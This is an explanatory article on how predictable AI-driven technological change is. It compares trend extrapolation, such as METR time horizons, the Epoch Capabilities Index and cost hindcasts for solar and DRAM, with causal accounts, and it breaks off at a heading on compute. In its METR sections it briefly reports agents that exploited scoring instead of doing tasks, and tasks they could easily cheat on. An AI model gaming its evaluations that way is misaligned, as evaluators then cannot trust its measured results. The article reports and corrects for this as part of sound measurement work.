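# How predictable is the pace of AI-driven technological change? Trend extrapolation compared with explanations from research, deployment and policy

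## What it means to forecast the pace of technology

Technological forecasting is the practice of predicting how a technology will develop. Its best-known result is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a computer chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, though Moore revised the predicted rate in 1975 to a doubling every two years.

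Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on the same kind of chart. They mostly concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing, running and correcting code. Governments and firms plan around these charts, and they would plan differently for 2027 than for 2031, so it matters whether the charts can show when changes will come or only their direction.

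### Direction, rate and date

A forecast of technological change can include a direction, a rate and a date. For example, a forecaster might predict that AI agents will handle longer programming jobs than they do today, that the length of those jobs will double every seven months, and that an agent will finish a month-long job by the summer of 2028.

The date is the hardest to get right because it depends on today's level, the rate of change, whether that rate holds, and a target defined precisely enough that people would agree on the day it was reached. Forecasters often differ on the target without noticing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi points out that people who discuss "timelines", the field's word for forecast dates, have different milestones in mind.

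The rate of progress can be uncertain even when its direction is clear. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

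### Capability, use and effects on other technologies

A forecast must also specify whether it concerns what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how fast other technologies change because of them, since these need not advance at the same rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, similarly distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. Its example is artificial general intelligence, defined as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. A computer scientist who expects it by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

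It is unclear how long the gaps last. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long as in the past for software that companies can distribute almost instantly.

The software market shows the difference on a small scale. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) asked whether organisations that can now build programs with AI agents have stopped buying them. Since 2023, the length of the test tasks that leading agents can complete has doubled about every 129 days. Purchased software still gained share in American investment over the period they studied, although in one survey of organisations, 32 percent of respondents said they had skipped at least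 one purchase because they could build the functions themselves. Malo and colleagues therefore treat their projections of capability as an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

AI may shorten the design of a drug or a battery, but someone still has to run the clinical trial or build the factory. Forecasting progress in technologies like these therefore requires both a forecast for AI and an account of which steps AI shortens.

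### Yardsticks for a long trend

A trend line needs a measure that stays useful over time, but AI tests soon become too easy to measure further progress. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual pattern, in which researchers introduce a benchmark (a standard test), models soon score near the maximum, and a harder test replaces it. Scores on the two tests can't be compared, so they can't be plotted as a single trend.

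One remedy is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and AI agents usually finish much faster. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. An agent with a two-hour horizon can still fail at some two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest.

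Another remedy is the capability index, a single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. For mathematics, Epoch AI computed such a score by using a statistical model to estimate the question difficulties and AI model abilities that best fit the recorded answers. The points have no natural unit. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the general Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success.

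Compute is the amount of calculation used to train models or run experiments. It is an input to progress, whereas the time horizon and the index measure results. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every equal period. Its doubling time is the time it takes to double. If a time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

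H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

and it reaches a target level H after t = d × log₂(H/H₀) months. The logarithm to base 2 simply counts doublings. A doubling time of 7 months corresponds to growth of about 10 percent a month, and one of 3.6 months to about 21 percent.

Exponential growth is hard to read on an ordinary graph. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. On a linear scale, nearly all the models in between would lie close to the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval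 of 166 to 240 days.

Few things grow exponentially for ever. Many follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off below a ceiling. The standard formula is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m)))

where K is the ceiling, m the moment at which growth reaches half of it, and r the early growth rate. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly counts, and the formula shrinks to K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt), an ordinary exponential. K and m now appear only as a single product. A high ceiling far in the future and a low ceiling close at hand therefore fit the early measurements almost equally well.

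METR says it did not fit an S-curve to its data partly because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the measurements produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, a good exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far off.

### From 16 hours to a working year

In May 2026 METR added a notice that its measurements of AI agents' time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so 16 hours is a reasonable starting point for a forecast. A working month of 167 hours is about 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7 doublings.

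How long those doublings take depends on which estimate one uses. Kwa and colleagues give a long-run doubling time of seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a faster one of 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Months to a working month (167 hours) | Months to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
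| 7 months | about 24 | about 49 |
| 3.6 months | about 12 | about 25 |

The direction is the same in both rows, with horizons lengthening past a month and then a year. The slower rate takes twice as long to reach each milestone, so the gap in months is wider at the later one. Starting from January 2027, the horizon reaches a working year in February 2029 at the faster rate and in February 2031 at the slower one.

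Neither rate is an outlier. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and estimates in January, it obtained a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had earlier projected a one-month horizon around mid-2029 from their full record, but about 2027 from the trend in 2024 and early 2025 alone. They had little confidence in the earlier date because the shorter period included only seven leading models.

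The starting level is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. At a doubling time of seven months, an agent that starts at 5 hours needs about 35 months to reach a working month, while one that starts at 66 hours needs about 9. The difference is also 26 months for reaching a working year, because a wrong starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount. The error from a wrong rate, by contrast, grows the further ahead one forecasts.

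Testing a forecast also requires a way to tell when the predicted capability has arrived. METR's revised set of tasks included 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and the rest had estimated times. Nobody could have used those tasks to confirm a horizon of 167 hours, whatever date the curve gave for it.

### Two families of forecast

The table takes for granted that each doubling time will last. Forecasters have two broad ways of arguing about whether it will.

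Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. It does not require a theory of progress. During the years on record, budgets grew, chips improved, researchers found better training methods and many ideas failed, yet the curve was regular. Forecasters who use this method infer that a long, regular record already reflects the causes of progress, including some that nobody has identified. A forecaster who lists the causes one by one may omit some or misjudge their weight. According to Sarma and colleagues, the method's strengths are that it rests on observable data, that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields such as chips, and that independent trend lines can be checked against one another. Their main reservation is that it assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

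A causal account starts from the research, hardware, money, deployment and policy that produce the pace. Its advocates argue that a trend lasts only while its causes do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that time horizons double every seven months, with half of the growth rate coming from rising compute and half from better methods. If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen to 14 months, and the point at which time horizons reach a working month in the example would move from 24 months away to 47. Someone extending the trend would notice the slowdown only as new models fell below the line, whereas someone with the causal account could have predicted it, provided that the even split was correct.

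That proviso is the weak point. Some causal models, for example, predict that advanced AI will arrive when available compute matches that of the human brain. Sarma and colleagues observe that estimates of the brain's capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the assumptions can shift the predicted date by decades. They still see value in such models because others can examine and dispute the stated assumptions.

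Causal accounts can point to faster or slower progress. Kwa and colleagues, whose paper is the standard example of trend extrapolation, name causes that could change the trend they measured. Training models specifically to act as agents and automating AI research would probably steepen it, while limits on the growth of compute could flatten it. Other causal arguments concern the use of AI and do not dispute the capability trend. One example is the view that AI is a "normal technology" that spreads only as fast as organisations can adapt to it.

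In practice, forecasters in each family also use methods from the other. A forecaster who explains progress by compute still has to estimate how much compute there will be in 2030, usually by extending the compute trend.

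## How well past trends predicted other technologies

Trend extrapolation is older than AI, and researchers can test it on many other technologies by running hindcasts. They give a method only the data up to some past date, then compare its predictions with what happened next. The largest hindcasts cover the costs of products such as memory chips, solar modules, plastics and beer.

### Moore's law as a random walk

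Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but researchers also use the name for a general claim, that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this general version on 53 technologies. Most earlier researchers had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond instead treated log cost as a random walk with drift:

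y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in log cost, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. The random shock in year t, n_t, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K.

If a shortage of materials pushes up the price of solar modules, a forecaster using a fitted line expects the price to return to that line, while one using a random walk applies the usual rate of decline from the new, higher price. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

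To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest log cost and added τ times the average yearly change over the previous m years. New shocks then push the cost away from the forecast, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. An average of m past changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². Adding the two gives

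expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Shocks cause most of the forecast error at short horizons, but error in the estimated rate contributes more once the forecast covers a longer period than the past record. For a ten-year forecast, the bracketed term is about 13 with 33 past changes and 30 with only 5. Because K is an estimate, the full formula also multiplies the result by (m−1)/(m−3), which matters only for short records.

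The formula also explains why very different technologies can share one distribution of errors. The speed of improvement does not appear in it because the forecast already allows for drift, which adds error only when it is misestimated. The only term specific to a technology is K, the size of its usual shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K is about 0.38 for DRAM, a type of memory chip, and 0.02 for milk, so missing the cost of DRAM by a factor of two is about as surprising as missing the cost of milk by 4 percent. Once each error is divided by K and by the square root of the bracket, errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same bell-shaped curve (a Student t distribution, which is close to normal when m is large).

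To check this, Farmer and Lafond made all 6,391 forecasts their data allowed, using five past changes for each and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. This is probably because shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the model fitted both the growth and the distribution of the errors well.

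Farmer and Lafond chose that value to match the errors, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. Still, a single value fit the errors across 20 forecast horizons and dozens of products. They also found that longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 past changes, the most they could test properly. This suggests that older data remained useful for estimating the current rate, at least for these technologies.

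### From an error in cost to an error in date

Farmer and Lafond state their errors in terms of cost, but a planner often wants to know when a technology will reach a given price. If log cost falls by |μ| a year, the conversion is roughly

error in the date (years) = error in log cost / |μ|

Their forecast for solar modules starts from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33. Ten years of decline at that rate brings the price to about $0.30 in 2023. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √13, or 0.54, in log cost. Dividing by 0.10 converts this to an uncertainty of 5.4 years in the date. With θ = 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 0.73 and the uncertainty in the date to about 7 years in either direction.

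The table repeats the calculation, with θ = 0.63, for three horizons.

| Years ahead of 2013 | Forecast price per watt | One standard deviation in price | One standard deviation in date | Chance that the price is below its 2013 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.50 | a factor of 1.6 | about 5 years | 86% |
| 10 | $0.30 | a factor of 2.1 | about 7 years | 92% |
| 20 | $0.11 | a factor of 3.2 | about 12 years | 96% |

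The direction becomes more certain as the horizon lengthens, because the accumulated decline outgrows the error. The date becomes less certain.

Dividing by the yearly rate is an approximation that makes the uncertainty look more symmetric than it is. Shocks have longer to accumulate the later the date, so prices can fall behind the forecast by more years than they can run ahead of it. In the full model, there is about a one in seven chance that modules cost less than $0.30 by 2018, five years early, and a one in six chance that they still cost more than that in 2035, twelve years late.

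More data would reduce the uncertainty only a little. Even if an endless record let us know the drift perfectly, the simple formula would still give an uncertainty of 4.7 years, down from 5.4, because most of it comes from future shocks.

When a technology improves faster, a given error in log cost corresponds to less time, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement also comes with larger shocks. Dates are therefore not much easier to predict for fast-moving technologies. For DRAM, which improved more than four times as fast as solar modules, the same ten-year calculation still leaves about four years of uncertainty.

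### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law is a pure trend extrapolation because it makes cost depend on time alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aircraft manufacture, proposed that cost depends on experience. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. A common explanation is that producers learn by doing, so Wright's law begins to give a causal account of falling costs.

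Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws and four rivals on 62 technologies. The rivals were Goddard's formula, which attributes falling costs to economies of scale and so uses annual production; Wright's law with a one-year lag; and two formulas that combine several causes. The combined formula that uses both time and cumulative production fitted past data well, but its extra parameter let it fit noise, and it predicted so badly that they removed it from the comparison.

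The remaining five laws performed similarly. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as a base-10 logarithm and took its square root, which grew linearly with the forecast horizon. It started between 0.16 and 0.19, depending on the law, and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. Using values in the middle of those ranges, the typical forecast is wrong by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten and by nearly a factor of three after twenty. For a technology whose cost falls by 10 percent a year, a factor of 1.5 is equivalent to about four years of cost decline. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind, but the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws.

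The near-tie has a mathematical explanation, which Sahal had suggested in 1979. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, as B × e^(−at), and that cumulative production x grows exponentially, as A × e^(gt). Solving the second expression for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = B × (x/A)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of a/g, so when production grows at a steady rate, the two laws are the same curve plotted against different axes. Production grew roughly exponentially in nearly all of the 62 cases, and the exponents that Nagy and colleagues measured were close to a/g.

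Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both laws. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Knowing future production added little because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years and so closely tracks the passage of time. For magnesium, annual output had a volatility of 0.63 in log terms, but cumulative output only 0.21.

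Lafond and colleagues estimated that the log of cumulative solar module production grew by 0.318 a year, and that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by 23 percent, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.38 in Wright's law. Multiplying the growth rate by this exponent gives a decline in log price of 0.121 a year, the same as their estimate from time alone.

The two laws give different forecasts if the growth of production changes. The price of solar modules halves every 5.7 years at a decline of 0.121 a year. Suppose a government withdrew its subsidies and the growth rate of cumulative production fell by half. Under Wright's law the price would then take about 11.5 years to halve, while under Moore's law it would still take 5.7 years. A policy that raised production would make solar modules reach any given price sooner, but only if Wright's law is right that rising production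 causes prices to fall.

Hindcasts have not established that growth in production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may also drive production. Lafond and colleagues cite work on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience did not grow exponentially, and on others that improved considerably before production had built up. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers a rival explanation. In its simulations, inventors combine existing ideas into new designs, and the rate of improvement depends at least partly on technical structure, such as how strongly a product's components interact. When they interact strongly, changing one part forces changes to others. On this view, extra investment would do less to change the pace. The model reproduces known patterns, which shows that this explanation is possible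 but does not rule out learning by doing.

Forecasters using Wright's law must decide which past production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, obtained materially different cost projections from the same learning rate by changing this assumption. If production of older designs counts towards a new design's experience, the next doubling of cumulative production takes far more units than if the count starts at zero.

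### Statistical models and expert estimates

The usual alternative to a statistical model is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues tested both methods on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They collected experts' past estimates of future costs, used Moore's and Wright's laws to generate forecasts from various past years using only earlier data, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges included the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer.

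Both methods nevertheless underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, these causes changed the pace in a way that past trends did not reveal. But the technologies shared one sector and one period, so the forecast errors are not independent. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a research centre's announcement of the study, reports the same warning from a co-author, who also calls for more research. Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, by contrast, tended to overestimate progress, though the evidence for this was weak at horizons of 11 years or less.

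Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts of ten technologies for 2030. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', even though the experts' earlier forecasts had been less accurate. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in earlier reviews, in which actual values fell outside experts' ranges too often. Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

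*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most detailed models of the energy economy also underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost. In these models, projected solar costs fell by 2.6 percent a year on average from 2010 to 2020, while actual costs fell by about 15 percent a year. A forecast that represents many causes can thus do worse than a simple trend if its assumptions about those causes are too cautious.

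Experts may be more useful when they judge a technology's characteristics rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one such method, which Sievert and colleagues introduced in 2024. Experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each must be customised for its site, and the researchers use the record of similar technologies to convert those ratings into a likely learning rate. When Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual past costs. The method is most valuable for new technologies, which have no long trend to extend.

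### Limits of the hindcasts

The technologies in these tests are not a random sample. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity. They used the complete record to decide which to drop, but a forecaster halfway through that record could not have known which technologies would keep improving. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and production, which excludes products that failed early. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias in their own data because much of it comes from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve when the technology has followed one.

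Newer work on how technologies spread has the same problem. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied the S-curves of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even when they started at 5 percent of full adoption and looked decades ahead. During the exponential phase, a forecast that is off by a factor of two is early or late by about one doubling time. But all 120 technologies had already completed most of their curve. Solar power has not, and the paper's 90 percent range for solar generation in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread.

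Nearly all of the cost hindcasts also follow a product that already existed, measured in a unit that stayed roughly the same. A watt of solar capacity is comparable across decades, but a television set is less so because its quality improved as its price fell, and Farmer and Lafond had no practical way to correct for that. Success at predicting the price of an existing product is only indirect evidence that trends can predict when something will first become possible, as many AI forecasts try to do. INET Oxford, where Farmer and Lafond work, now plans to extend this research to the performance and spread of AI.

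Some trends in the historical record ended or reversed. The cost of building coal power plants in the United States fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond left such breaks in the data for the 53 technologies they tested, so their error estimates account for breaks occurring as often as they did in that sample. The estimates can't be used to predict which trend will break next. Trends can also accelerate. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

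The data contain very few technologies whose production stopped growing. Lafond and colleagues had to leave out electric ranges because their production did not grow, and Nagy and colleagues say they would need more cases of uneven growth to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's. The hindcasts therefore provide little evidence about how much slower progress becomes when investment and production level off.

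## Measured trends in AI capability and the case for extending them

AI ability has no fixed unit like the watt, so researchers who want to track it over a long period have to construct a measure. METR bases its time horizon on how long tasks take skilled people, and Epoch AI bases its capability index on the overlap between benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, measures task length because agents seem to fail more often from being unable to string many steps together than from lacking the knowledge or skill for any single step. The time experts needed for a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

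To measure that time, METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. These professionals have never seen the project, and someone familiar with it would probably be faster. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

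METR then gives the model a scaffold, software that supplies tools and manages the model's steps, and runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers check for runs in which the model exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The results are a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, the fit estimates two numbers for each model, the horizon h and a slope β. If t is the length of a task, the probability of success can be written as

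p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^β, so success falls off faster when the slope β is larger. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this to be untrue for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

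The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, depends heavily on the required success rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. Over the 3.4 doublings from the shorter length to the longer, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling cuts them by about a third (a logistic slope, β, of about 0.41). Extending the same curve to 99 percent success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

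METR has found similar trends at 50 and 80 percent reliability. If the gap between the two stayed at 3.4 doublings and the doubling time were seven months, a user who needed 80 percent reliability would wait about two years longer than one who needed 50 percent.

The last step is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ H = a + T/d

T is a model's release date in months from some starting point, a is the level at that point, and d is the doubling time. METR normally uses only models that set a record when they came out. It gets a confidence interval by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the tasks and runs.

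### METR's estimates from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's first release, in March 2025, covered models from 2019 to 2025 and gave the doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026 METR revised the task set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing the description or human time of 53 others. This brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that an agent could easily cheat on. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The table shows the results for six of them.

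| Model | Horizon with the old tasks | Horizon with the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

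Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. It had also switched testing software, but that explained only a small share of the changes.

The choice of tasks therefore affects when a forecaster expects a milestone to be reached. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, so shortening the doubling time from 165 to 131 days brings that milestone forward by nearly four months.

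The doubling time for the whole record stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates, which determine the early end of the trend line.

The new tasks soon became too easy as well. METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks it usually fails to find the length at which success crosses 50 percent. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model's horizon at roughly 16 hours, the edge of the range METR considered reliable.

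METR responded with an update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November 2026. It added tasks estimated to take humans much longer and others that were more open-ended. The doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024. It corresponds to a tenfold increase each year, compared with a 3.3-fold increase at the original doubling time of seven months.

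The update also covered work that calls for judgment, where models trailed people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

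METR chose these tasks because they matter for automating AI research. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a program can check the answer at once, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

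These results limit what the 3.6-month figure can predict. A forecaster can extend the trend for long programming tasks, but can't use a single round of tests in which no design was useful to estimate how fast models are improving at designing evaluations, or when they will do it well.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. A capability index avoids this by using existing benchmark results, but no single benchmark can distinguish between models across the whole range of ability. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

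Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined such tests together through the models that had taken more than one of them. Suppose that an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and that the middling model and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middling model's two scores show how much harder the second test is, which makes it possible to compare the old model with the new one. Ho and colleagues did this for all their data at once with the equation

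score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They looked for the model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that came closest to reproducing those scores. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

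On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation gives them WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 percent, a difference of only ten percentage points, but harder benchmarks separate the two models clearly.

The capabilities of leading models rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the equation contains no dates or information about computing power. The rate was 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

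To interpret the units, Ho and colleagues compared models' capability with their METR time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and growth of 0.55 units a year corresponded to the horizon doubling every four to five months.

Extending the line by three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end of that interval is 3.5 doublings above the lower end, so at the same rate of growth, AI would reach it 14 to 18 months later. The interval reflects only uncertainty in the data, and Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

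They also tested the method on past data. A straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

### Did the public index speed up in 2026?

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale, and Epoch AI updates it as new results come in. The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is fairly strong. Ho and colleagues used a computer to estimate when the trend changed, and the estimate was April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below their threshold of 2. Their procedure also has a high false positive rate, averaging 38 percent on simulated data with no acceleration.

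Epoch AI's comparison of curves supports the same conclusion. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best across the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The exception was a score based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though its data covered only about a year before reasoning models.

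It is less clear that progress on the index sped up again in 2026. The newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Its author was sceptical of that reading and considers it untenable once one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took into account.

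The disagreement matters most for forecasts several years out, because a steeper slope, unlike a single jump, moves distant milestones more than near ones. A few more public releases should make the two readings easier to distinguish. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, two to three months of results were usually enough to detect a doubling of the rate if the scores were not too noisy.

### The growth of training compute

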